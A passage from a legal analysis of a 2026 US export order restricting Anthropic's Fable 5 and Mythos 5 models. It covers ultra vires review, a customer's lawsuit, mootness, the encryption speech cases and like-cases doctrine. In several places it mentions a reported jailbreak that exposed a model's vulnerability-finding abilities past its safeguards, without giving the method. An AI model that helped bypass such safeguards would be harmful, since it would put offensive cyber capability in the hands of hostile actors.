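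Changji also relied on the Department's regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before the Department lists anyone. Katsas doubted that breaking an agency's own regulation can ever count as ultra vires. Even if it can, he wrote, this kind of review offers "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation", because that would restore the APA test Congress had removed. A developer that compared its restricted model with rival models still on sale would be disputing facts and explanations, so this part of the opinion would damage its case the most.

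The Supreme Court has since narrowed this route. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged a licence to store nuclear waste but did not qualify for review under the statute that governs such licences. The majority refused to let them use ultra vires review instead. Borrowing a comparison from the D.C. Circuit, it likened these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. It also held that they are unavailable where a statute provides a meaningful opportunity for judicial review or forecloses every other form of it. The export statute does neither, so a developer can still bring the claim, but it has little reason to expect judges to relax the test. The developer also cannot turn a statutory objection into a constitutional one by arguing that an official who exceeds a statute violates the separation of powers.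 The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over closing a naval shipyard.

The objections to the June order would fare quite differently under this test.

| Objection | What it depends on | Prospects in ultra vires review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival models could do the same things | The Department's facts and reasoning | Almost none |
| The order reached far beyond military intelligence | The Department's own regulation | Poor, since a regulation may not count |
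| Remote use is not an export | The statutory definition, regulations and past advice | Poor to fair |
| Nobody had first identified the technology | Section 4817 | Fair |
| The order restricted informational materials | An express limit in section 4817 | Fair, if the term covers a model or its answers |

Remote access was one of the best arguments against the order on an ordinary reading of the law, but it is much weaker here. Congress defined "export" with the word "includes", so the definition can cover things it doesn't list. The Department's three opinions on cloud computing are evidence that its policy changed, but an unexplained change is a problem under the APA. The pending Remote Access Security Act would help even less, because Changji also cited a pending bill that would have given the Department the disputed power, and Katsas held that an unenacted bill "does not give rise to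 a clear and mandatory legal command".

The missing identification step is a more promising ground because section 4817 itself requires it, and Kessler told the House that the order had gone through no interagency review. The government would probably rely on the catch-all power in section 4813(a)(16) and argue, as it successfully did in Changji's case, that nothing in section 4817 expressly forbids acting earlier under another power. But Lutnick did not cite the catch-all power in June. The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, and according to Millett, an earlier D.C. Circuit decision applied that rule to ultra vires suits. It is hard to say how much protection the rule gives, because Katsas relied on the catch-all power without discussing whether the Department had invoked it when it listed Changji.

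### Legion's lawsuit

An Anthropic customer raised some of these questions in court while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, which has to follow the FedEx and Changji decisions. Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order covered directly. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick was among the defendants and quotes the company's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion claimed that AI develops so quickly that it could never make up the progress it lost while the model was offline.

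Legion LegalTech asked the court to set aside the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the Commerce Department and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main sanctions statute) and the APA. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026), Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model on a remote server, and that all frontier models can review code for vulnerabilities. Section 4821 was a direct obstacle to the APA claim. The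 argument about other frontier models was that like cases should be treated alike, which carries almost no weight in ultra vires review. The strongest claim was probably that the Department had exceeded the export statute.

The sanctions statute is relevant, although Lutnick had not relied on it, because its Berman Amendment protects "informational materials", including publications, films and recordings. Legion raised this protection in paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint, according to Harvard Law Review. Section 4817 applies the same limit to interim export controls, so it is the kind of express prohibition required for ultra vires review.

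It is unclear whether the protection covers Fable 5. Users receive text from the model, and in 2020 another judge of the same Washington court held that a Commerce Department ban on TikTok downloads probably violated the protection because the app carried its users' videos and messages. But people had made those videos and messages. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, has also long limited the protection to works already complete at the time of the transaction, and Fable 5 writes its answer only after the customer asks. A judge who accepted that limit might protect a finished report written by Fable 5 but not access to the model. If the question is close, the government wins, because an agency does not violate a clear prohibition by taking one side of an uncertain question.

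Legion would also have had to show standing. A plaintiff needs a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court can put right, which is harder to prove when the government has regulated someone other than the plaintiff. Legion's injury was the loss of a model it had a contract to use. Causation was the weak point, because Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had switched the model off. Legion anticipated this objection in its complaint, quoted by TechRadar, arguing that Anthropic "took no independent action" and merely obeyed a government command under threat of penalties.

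That argument should succeed. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules that applied only to carmakers, because rules that put more electric cars on the road predictably reduce fuel sales. Legion's case on causation was more direct, at least for its Canadian developers, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve them without a licence. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality, but a worldwide shutdown was predictable when the Department gave the company about 90 minutes to comply.

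### Mootness after a withdrawal

No judge ruled on these questions. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, links the dismissal to the return of international access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

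If Legion had continued its case, the government would almost certainly have argued that it was moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes and the order Legion wanted ended no longer existed. The United States (2026) made this argument in a July brief in a suit over a fund it had abandoned, citing a Supreme Court decision that a case is moot once challengers have "the precise relief" they requested. The argument can succeed quickly, and NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’ Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* reports that a judge ended one such suit after the acting attorney general told lawmakers that the fund would not go ahead, although the judge had pressed the government's lawyer about President Trump's continuing public support for it.

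Two exceptions cover conduct that may happen again. Under the voluntary cessation doctrine, a defendant who stops the challenged conduct after being sued must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued over his place on the No Fly List. The government removed him and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the case was still live, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

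Anthropic's position would have been better than Fikre's because it received no promise at all, and Lutnick expressly kept the right to bring the requirement back. The government's best reply is that the facts had changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime, and Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. On this view, a later order would respond to a different risk and deserve its own lawsuit. That is reasonable for the jailbreak, but it does not answer the legal objections, because whether remote access counts as an export does not depend on how good the safeguards are.

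The other exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short to litigate fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day order ends before an appeal, but the letter set no end date and applied "until further notice". The government could argue that the order was brief only because it chose to withdraw it, and the question would again be whether the voluntary cessation exception applies.

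A customer has more trouble than a developer meeting the repetition requirement. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (in an interview that Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* picked up). That is a good policy question, but the court would consider how likely *Legion* was to lose a model again. The government can therefore use a short order to obtain commitments from a developer, then lift the order before a judge rules. The developer has the best claim to keep a case alive, but it has just settled and may not want to litigate.

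### The encryption cases

Section 4821 does not stop a court from hearing constitutional claims. A court can therefore hear a class-of-one equal protection claim, but almost any rational explanation for the order will defeat it. A due process claim requires a protected interest, and the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a dispute over imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A First Amendment claim is more promising, and the main precedents for it come from earlier litigation over software exports.

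In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Anyone sending it abroad, or posting it online where foreigners could download it, needed a licence. Three Americans sued, and the courts reached a different result in each case.

The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography book containing printed source code but not a disk holding the same code. The book was a nearly perfect comparison, but it did not help him in court. In 1996 the federal district court in Washington held that the arms export statute barred review of the decision to classify the disk as a weapon. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not with any idea it expressed. The judge also found it rational to treat the disk differently because a disk is easier to put to use. In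 1997, after the president had moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's control, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the speech claim.

As a graduate student in mathematics, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the export licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court accepted that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had no firm deadline for deciding some applications,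 and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The exclusion from judicial review, which protects export orders from Administrative Procedure Act (APA) claims, therefore counted against the licensing scheme under the First Amendment.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so that victory no longer stands as precedent. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules until 2003, when the district judge dismissed the suit because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

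The remaining plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It also held that the code's function affects how much the government may regulate it. Because the rules had just changed, the court returned the case to the district court without striking them down.

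The digital rights group EFF, which supported the challenge to the encryption rules, now cites these cases against the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argues that they established that "code is speech" and that courts recognised the government was overreaching. The first claim is broadly right about source code, but the second overstates the results, since Karn lost, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein, and Junger's case ended without a ruling against the government. The Commerce Department gave way on encryption before the courts settled the question.

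### Applying the encryption cases to a hosted model

The argument that code is speech is mostly irrelevant to a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read. Anthropic did not, and its customers never see the weights or source code of Fable 5. Even if they could see the weights, they would learn little from reading billions of numbers. The Bernstein panel expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, which people do not ordinarily read either. The encryption cases would help a researcher challenge an order that barred publication of a model's weights, but the researcher would still have to explain what the weights express.

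A better argument focuses on the model's answers, because an order that stops a company from sending text to readers looks more like a restriction on speech than one that stops it from shipping a disk abroad. But courts have not settled whether a model's output is the developer's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

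Other judges have had less difficulty applying the First Amendment to AI output, usually because a person was responsible for the words or the law already treated them as communication. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on deceptive election content after a man who made parody videos with AI challenged it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation rules, including their First Amendment protections, to a false statement by ChatGPT and ruled for OpenAI. Justice Barrett made a similar distinction in a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). She wrote that a company that uses an algorithm to carry out its own editorial choices is probably expressing itself, but that the case may be different if the company leaves an AI system to decide what is objectionable. Anthropic could point out that it trains Claude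 to follow values it has written down. This resembles an editorial policy more than most software does, but it hardly makes each line of Claude's debugging advice a statement by Anthropic.

Users' rights may therefore be the safer basis for a challenge. Americans have a right to receive information, even from abroad, and people use these models to write articles, software and legal briefs. EFF argues that free expression requires access to tools. Foreign users outside the country are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights. Legion's Canadian developers could not have sued on First Amendment grounds, but Legion itself or a foreign student in Boston could have tried.

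If a judge accepts that access to a model involves speech, the June order shares the features that troubled the Bernstein panel. Lutnick required Anthropic to get permission in advance, for an indefinite period, and gave no standard for granting it. However, the prior restraint cases about official discretion concern rules closely tied to expression. Export licensing covers machine tools and chemicals as well as software, and a judge might treat Fable 5 as another useful machine. The government would also argue that it was worried about working exploit code, and that nobody has a right to deliver a functioning weapon just because it is text.

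A court would probably apply the intermediate standard from *Junger*, which requires the government to show that the harm is real, that the order helps prevent it, and that the order doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. If GPT-5.5 gives the same answers to the same foreign users, an order against Fable 5 alone does little to prevent the harm, and a judge applying this standard may examine evidence that section 4821 keeps out of an APA case. The order's worldwide scope would also be hard to justify. The government could still defend singling out Fable 5 with evidence that a jailbroken Fable 5 can do much more than its rivals, and *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that judges may accept officials' predictions about security even when a restriction burdens speech.

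A retaliation claim avoids the debate over model output because it concerns what Anthropic's executives said in public. Hegseth's celebration of the order would be evidence for it. The Commerce Department could respond by pointing to Amazon's warning the night before and to its own decision to lift the restriction within three weeks.

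## When an agency must treat similar products alike

Under a well-established part of arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why it did not. Anthropic's complaint that rival models could do the same things draws on this rule, though the complaint carries little weight in an export case. The rule binds most federal regulators, and it binds the Defense Department when it excludes a supplier under section 3252, but an agency can often satisfy it with a well-supported explanation.

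### The rule and its elements

An early case grew out of the quiz show scandals. Daniel Enright and Jack Barry produced television quiz shows in which some contestants secretly received help with the answers. They also owned a Florida radio station, and in 1964 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew its licence because of the deception. The NBC network had broadcast the shows and for a time owned them. A hearing examiner found that NBC had ignored evidence of the cheating until public pressure forced it to act. Yet six days after refusing to reconsider the producers' case, the Commission renewed several of NBC's licences without mentioning the quiz shows.

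In *Melody Music, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the Commission to explain why it had treated the producers and the network differently. Chief Judge Bazelon did not hold that they deserved the same result. A distinction was easy to imagine, since the Commission had found that Enright and Barry tried to frustrate the early investigations, while NBC claimed to have been duped. But the Commission had to state the distinction itself, and listing factual differences would not be enough. It also had to explain "the relevance of those differences" to the purposes of the communications statute. This requirement matters for AI models because any two models differ in dozens of ways, most of which have nothing to do with the danger an official wants to prevent.

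*Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996) concerned how similar two cases must be. Pipeline companies had signed contracts to pay for a minimum amount of natural gas whether or not they took it. The Interior Department, which collects royalties on gas from federal and Indian land, lost a case in another court and agreed not to charge royalties on these payments unless the pipeline later took gas in return. It then demanded $20,000 in royalties from Samedan, a producer that had accepted $100,000 to release a pipeline from such a contract. The D.C. Circuit barred the Department from collecting. It found the two kinds of payment "functionally indistinguishable" for royalty purposes because neither paid for gas that anyone had taken out of the ground.

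Judge Rogers dissented. In her view the Department had agreed only to wait until someone produced the gas, and Samedan had since produced it and sold it to other buyers. The judges accepted the same facts but disagreed about which ones mattered, and judges comparing two AI models could easily do the same.

The D.C. Circuit stated the rule in *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007). If an agency makes an exception for one company, it must make one in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction". The Commission charges utilities an annual fee based on how much electricity they transmit, and utilities had until the end of 2002 to correct their figures for 2001. The Commission accepted a correction that Kansas City Power and Light filed two months late, but refused one that Westar filed in December 2003 for similar errors.

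Most of the regulator's reasons, such as the need for final bills, applied equally to both companies, so those reasons did not explain why it had favoured one of them. Its remaining reason was that its own auditors had delayed the Kansas City company's filing, but the judges found "not a shred of evidence" for this. At the hearing, the regulator's lawyer offered a better explanation, that the Kansas City correction had arrived before the bills went out and Westar's had not. That explanation came too late, under the same principle as in *Chenery*.

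A challenger has to show that the agency treated a similar case better. If it does, the agency loses unless it gave a reason at the time that is relevant to the statute's purpose and supported by the record. *The Limits of Intra-Agency Precedent in Arbitrary-and-Capricious Review* (Shrock, 2021) lists this duty to justify different treatment among the D.C. Circuit's tests for the energy regulator. Courts normally compare decisions only within one agency, so the Commerce Department and the Pentagon do not have to treat a model the same way.

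### Two restricted products that won

In *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), the makers of three contrast agents sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their products were tiny gas-filled bubbles that doctors inject so that the heart shows up better on ultrasound. The FDA was reviewing all three as drugs. It was reviewing a fourth, from Molecular Biosystems, as a medical device, and its device reviewers asked for much less evidence than its drug reviewers did. The opinion contrasts the demands on Molecular Biosystems with those on one of the plaintiffs, DuPont Merck:

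| Requirement | Molecular Biosystems (device) | DuPont Merck (drug) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that the images are accurate | A study on dogs | Trials on people |
| People exposed in safety testing | About 300 | More than 500 |
| Design of the clinical studies | Everyone knew which agent the patient received | Sponsor and patient did not know |
| Safety checks after the injection | Once, after at least 48 hours | At 24, 48 and 72 hours |

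DuPont Merck put its extra costs at $1.5 million or more. Another plaintiff, Sonus, estimated that the drug route had added over $3 million to the cost of its clinical studies.

Molecular Biosystems argued that the products differed because all its bubbles formed in the factory, whereas some of its rivals' bubbles formed only when a doctor prepared the injection or when the patient's body heat acted on the liquid. The plaintiffs replied that the only difference, the material that held the bubbles, had no medical significance. Judge Friedman agreed and noted that the FDA had offered no evidence to the contrary. All four products probably met the legal definitions of both a drug and a device, so the FDA could have regulated them as either. But it could not send near-identical products down two routes, "one more treacherous than the other, for no apparent reason".

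The remedy delayed all the companies. The judge stopped the FDA from acting on Molecular Biosystems' application, which it was due to do the same day. He also froze the plaintiffs' applications until the FDA had answered their petitions for equal treatment. In July the FDA decided to regulate all the agents as drugs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. The plaintiffs had won, but they still faced the stricter route, and now their competitor did too.

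Courts later rejected that solution. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the FDA had chosen to regulate ultrasound agents as drugs because all of them would qualify as drugs, but not all would qualify as devices. The agency then treated all contrast agents as drugs for more than 20 years, until a company called Genus argued that its product was a device. In 2019 a federal judge held that Congress had not given the FDA discretion to regulate devices as drugs. FDA Law Blog's *Court Decides FDA Can’t Regulate Device as Drug* (2019) reports that the judge rejected the agency's reliance on *Bracco*. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2021. An agency that wants to treat products alike by tightening its rules therefore needs statutory power to apply the stricter rules to all of them.

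*United States of America v. Diapulse Corporation of America* (1984) concerned a more unusual device, a machine that sent short bursts of electromagnetic energy into the body. Its peak power was up to 975 watts, but its average was no more than 38. An ordinary medical heating machine had a peak of about 200 watts and an average of 100. Diapulse's makers claimed that the pulses healed tissue by some means other than heat. The FDA rejected the claim and by 1972 had obtained a permanent injunction against the machine.

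A former Diapulse employee then built a similar machine, the Magnatherm. He adjusted it to produce some heat and agreed to sell it only as a heating device, and the FDA allowed this in 1973. The Diapulse company modified its own machine similarly and eventually offered to use the same label, but the FDA refused. The agency had also persuaded a court to tighten the injunction in 1974 to bar the company from selling any pulsed machine.

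The FDA argued that it had approved the Magnatherm under older heating standards and that the two machines' pulses differed in width and frequency. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that these differences were real but found them irrelevant. It called comparing the two as heaters "transparently disingenuous". An ordinary heating machine was simpler and cheaper, so nobody would buy either pulsed machine for its heat. The government's lawyer had conceded that only people who believed in the pulses would choose a Magnatherm.

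The Second Circuit let the company sell the modified machine with the Magnatherm's label. It kept the ban on the original Diapulse because it deferred to the FDA's scientific view that the pulses did not heal anyone. But it wrote that deference to an agency's expertise is "not a license to a regulatory agency to treat like cases differently". The FDA remained free to ban both modified machines or to allow every machine of this type. The trial judge had also found a pattern of bias against the company, but the appeals court did not need to decide whether he was right. A developer that can show an agency treated similar products differently therefore does not have to prove that officials were biased against it.

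### Starting with one product

The government also has good precedents. In 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, confined jet skis and similar craft to 14 of the 4,000 square nautical miles in a new marine sanctuary off Monterey, California, and left other vessels alone. A district court found this arbitrary, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in *Personal Watercraft Industry Association v. Department of Commerce* (1995). Judge Randolph wrote that an agency may deal with one part of a problem before it is ready to deal with the rest. He compared NOAA to someone who treats a patient's headache and sore throat but leaves a hangnail for later, which nobody would call arbitrary.

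Government lawyers would cite this case in almost any dispute over a model-specific restriction. But NOAA had prepared thoroughly. It had held three public hearings and received more than 1,200 comments, and everyone who commented on jet skis agreed they were a problem. Riders had harassed sea otters, damaged kelp forests and menaced swimmers. NOAA explained that the craft were small, fast and manoeuvrable and tended to operate close to shore, where the wildlife was. It also explained why it was not yet restricting other vessels, which it was still studying with the Coast Guard.

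NOAA had also regulated an open class, a category defined by features that any product may come to have rather than by a fixed list of names. The rule covered any motor vessel that was under 15 feet long, could exceed 15 knots, and had room for no more than two people, whoever built it. A rule against one manufacturer's jet skis would have been much harder to defend, because its competitors' jet skis would also have frightened the otters.

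One part of the decision could hurt a developer's case. The jet ski makers wanted NOAA to add its material on other vessels, such as oil tankers, to the court record. The judges refused because NOAA had already filed everything it relied on for the jet ski rule. A developer might likewise fail to obtain an agency's tests of rival models if the agency says it never used them.

The government's best support for orders against a single company comes from competition law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Moog Industries, which made car parts, to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog wanted the order put on hold until the FTC stopped Moog's competitors from doing the same thing. In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court refused. It wrote that the timing of such orders depends on factors "peculiarly within the expert understanding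 of the Commission", and that courts may interfere only if there is a "patent abuse of discretion". A company must also ask the FTC for a delay before it asks a court.

Universal-Rundle, a maker of plumbing fixtures, tried again with more evidence. It gave customers about 10% off truckload orders, and the FTC found that this put smaller buyers at an unlawful disadvantage. The company replied that its main competitors gave about 18% off. It also had less than 6% of the market, had lost money three years running, and expected to lose sales if it alone had to stop. An appeals court suspended the order and told the FTC to investigate the whole industry.

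The Supreme Court reversed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). The company had shown that its competitors gave discounts, but not that those discounts harmed competition as its own did. Chief Justice Warren added that even proof of identical violations would not necessarily require the FTC to delay enforcement. But he wrote that the FTC does not have "unbridled power" to bring proceedings that will "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

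In the FTC cases, both companies had broken a law that already applied to their whole industry. If export law had clearly required a licence for models like Fable 5, and several developers had ignored it, those cases would let the Commerce Department start with Anthropic. But no official has publicly accused Anthropic of breaking export law by releasing Fable 5, and the licence requirement began with the June letter. Courts let agencies choose whom to pursue first partly because agencies lack the resources to prosecute everyone at once. That reason is weaker for a short letter, which the Department could have sent to two developers with little more work than sending it to one. Most of the work would have been finding out whether the other developer's model posed the same danger.

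Enforcement discretion also protects an agency's decision not to act against a rival. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for lethal injection. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. So Anthropic could not have sued to make the Commerce Department restrict GPT-5.5. But Justice Rehnquist also noted that when an agency does use its power against someone, a court has an action to review. Anthropic could still challenge the order against it and cite the department's failure to restrict GPT-5.5 as evidence that the order made no sense.

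### Changes of policy

Lawyers often cite the like-cases rule together with the rule on changes of policy, which concerns an agency's consistency over time. The FCC had for years tolerated isolated swearing on television, but then decided that a single expletive could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change under the APA in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It has to explain more if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

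The Court applied this test in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Two companies that wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had told applicants what evidence to submit, then rejected them for not submitting something else. The justices first asked whether the FDA had changed its position. They found that it had not done so on the scientific evidence, and they sent a remaining question about the companies' marketing plans back to the lower court.

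An agency can defend treating similar applicants differently by pointing to a change in policy. If it has decided to become stricter, it may treat this year's applicant worse than last year's, as long as it acknowledges the change. In a footnote to *Melody Music*, the D.C. Circuit refused to consider a policy change as an explanation because the FCC had decided the two cases at virtually the same time.

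AI developers release new models every few months, so an official could plausibly claim that a new policy begins with the latest one, and that GPT-5.5 was not restricted because it was already on the market. But Fable 5 was also on the market when the Commerce Department restricted it, three days after its release. The Department would have had to explain why it could withdraw one public model and not the other. The change-of-policy rule better fits a different objection to the June order, that the Department had abandoned its long-standing advice on cloud services without admitting it.

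### Class-of-one claims

The constitutional counterpart of the like-cases rule comes from *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). An Illinois village demanded more land from Grace Olech than from other owners before it would connect her house to the water supply. She believed the village was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her sue without requiring proof of ill will. Justice Breyer would have relied on the alleged ill will, because he feared that every zoning dispute could otherwise become a constitutional case.

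Eight years later the Court narrowed the claim in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist had lost her job at a state agency and said her superiors had singled her out for arbitrary and malicious reasons. The justices held that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. The Court reasoned that some decisions depend on so many personal judgements that unequal results are unavoidable. It gave the example of a police officer who tickets only one of many speeding drivers. Being the only one ticketed does not by itself give that driver a claim.

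A developer whose only complaint is that the government bought a competitor's model would probably lose under *Engquist*. The Court stressed that the government has more freedom when it manages its own affairs than when it regulates the public, and at least one federal appeals court has extended the decision to contractors. The case for applying *Engquist* to an export licence requirement is weaker, because the requirement is regulation. Officials could still argue that judging a model's danger is as individual a decision as judging an employee.

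Even if *Engquist* did not bar Anthropic's equal protection claim, Mythos 5's lead in cybersecurity would almost certainly defeat it, whether or not anyone at the Commerce Department considered that lead in June. But under the APA, the Department could rely on that lead only if it had done so at the time.

### Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5

Had the APA applied to the June order, Anthropic's easiest argument would have been that the Commerce Department had not compared Fable 5 with similar models. The letter cited laws about foreign military intelligence, but those laws are as relevant to GPT-5.5 as to Fable 5. Like the energy regulator's concern for final bills in *Westar*, they could not explain treating the two differently. An unnamed official later told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but the letter did not give that explanation. To defend the order, the Department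 would have needed a document comparing the models, written before the evening of 12 June. Such a document may exist, because Jeffrey Kessler, the Department's head of export controls, told Congress that an evaluation had taken place. If it does not, the order would probably have failed, though the Department could have issued a new one with better reasons.

Under *Melody Music*, which similarities would count depends on the purpose of the law. The regulation that Lutnick cited is meant to keep American technology away from certain foreign military intelligence services. The relevant difference between the models would therefore be anything such a service could do with Fable 5 but not with GPT-5.5.

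The government's best argument for treating Mythos differently is its raw capability. EFF argues that Mythos may be only a modest improvement, that competitors are closing the gap, and that models with similar offensive abilities have not been subject to export controls. But it also points out that Anthropic at first called Mythos too dangerous for public release. Anthropic will struggle to argue that other models are functionally indistinguishable from Mythos after describing it as more capable than any of them.

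*Diapulse* helps the government here, although the government lost that case. The judges looked past the Magnatherm's label and asked what a buyer could get out of the machine. A judge could likewise look past Fable 5's safeguards to the abilities it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic would reply that, in its tests, the reported jailbreak exposed only abilities that GPT-5.5 already offered. The judge would then have to decide whether to assess Fable 5 by what that jailbreak exposed or by what a better one might expose. *State Farm* lets an agency act on an uncertain prediction if it explains the evidence, so the government would probably win this point if its testers had written down why they expected a better jailbreak to expose more.

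The Department left Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, unrestricted, although Anthropic says that model found the vulnerabilities too. This helps the Department answer an accusation of bias, because it suggests the Department was not simply targeting everything Anthropic made. But it also makes the jailbreak's results a poor reason for the order, because the Department tolerated the same results from another Anthropic model.

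If the Department instead based the restriction on weak safeguards, it would need to know how well GPT-5.5's safeguards resisted similar attacks and what the model produced when they failed. Nothing in the public record shows that officials ran such a test before 12 June. The FDA lost *Bracco* partly because it had no evidence of how the products differed, and an agency that has tested only one developer's safeguards is in much the same position.

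The Department's letter of 26 June would make the safeguards argument harder still. For the next four days, Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the foreign staff of approved organisations without a licence, but it needed a licence to give the same people Fable 5, which has more safeguards. The Department could say that it was lifting the controls in stages and had started with the organisations that most needed Mythos for defence. *Personal Watercraft* supports working in stages, but it does not explain why those organisations could safely use the more dangerous version and not the one with more safeguards.

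A foreign officer can reach a product with open sign-up more easily than one reserved for selected partners, which is a fair reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly than Mythos 5. But the public could also use GPT-5.5, so availability does not justify treating Fable 5 more strictly than that model. GPT-5.6 is a more useful comparison for the government, because OpenAI released it in late June only to partners the government had approved. The Commerce Department could argue that it held both companies to the same standard and needed an order only for the one that would not agree. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 is a poor comparison, even though it passed Anthropic's tests, because the department does not decide what a Chinese developer may offer from China and so had not favoured Kimi over Fable 5. Kimi is relevant only to whether the order could achieve much.

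Officials gave Anthropic's response to the warning as their immediate reason for acting. A regulator may sensibly treat a company that fixes a flaw overnight differently from one that leaves it open, because the danger lasts longer in the second case. But the record has to support the accusation. In *Westar*, the judges checked the dates to see whether the auditors could have caused the late filing. A judge reviewing the June order would likewise examine the hours between Thursday evening and Friday afternoon, and would want to know whether anyone had told Anthropic enough to fix the flaw. Anthropic also has no obvious comparator, since no public report describes OpenAI receiving a similar warning and keeping its model online.

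The response to the warning explains less than officials suggested. It has no clear connection to Mythos 5, because the jailbreak did not involve that model. If the Department was reacting to the refusal rather than to the unfixed flaw, it was penalising a company for declining a voluntary request. The export statute does not make refusing an informal request a ground for control.

The Department could have avoided most of these problems by writing a page of reasons. It would have needed to explain how far Mythos 5's abilities exceeded those of the other models the Department had tested, why it believed a jailbreak could expose those abilities in Fable 5, and what it planned to do about the next model to reach the same level. Anthropic could still have disputed the evidence, but a court would probably have deferred to the Department on it.

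Without such reasons, Anthropic would probably have won, but it might not have gained much, because the Department could have restored equal treatment by requiring a licence for GPT-5.5 as well, if export law covered remote access to a model. OpenAI would then have been in the position of Molecular Biosystems, and Anthropic would still have needed a licence.

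## How a California court ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The APA applied to the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under section 3252, so a judge could examine the evidence for it in a way that export law would have prevented in June. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco examined that evidence twice in 2026, granting Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March and ruling for it on most of its claims in August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Its only remaining reason for excluding Claude alone was that it did not trust Anthropic.

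### From "all lawful uses" to the designation

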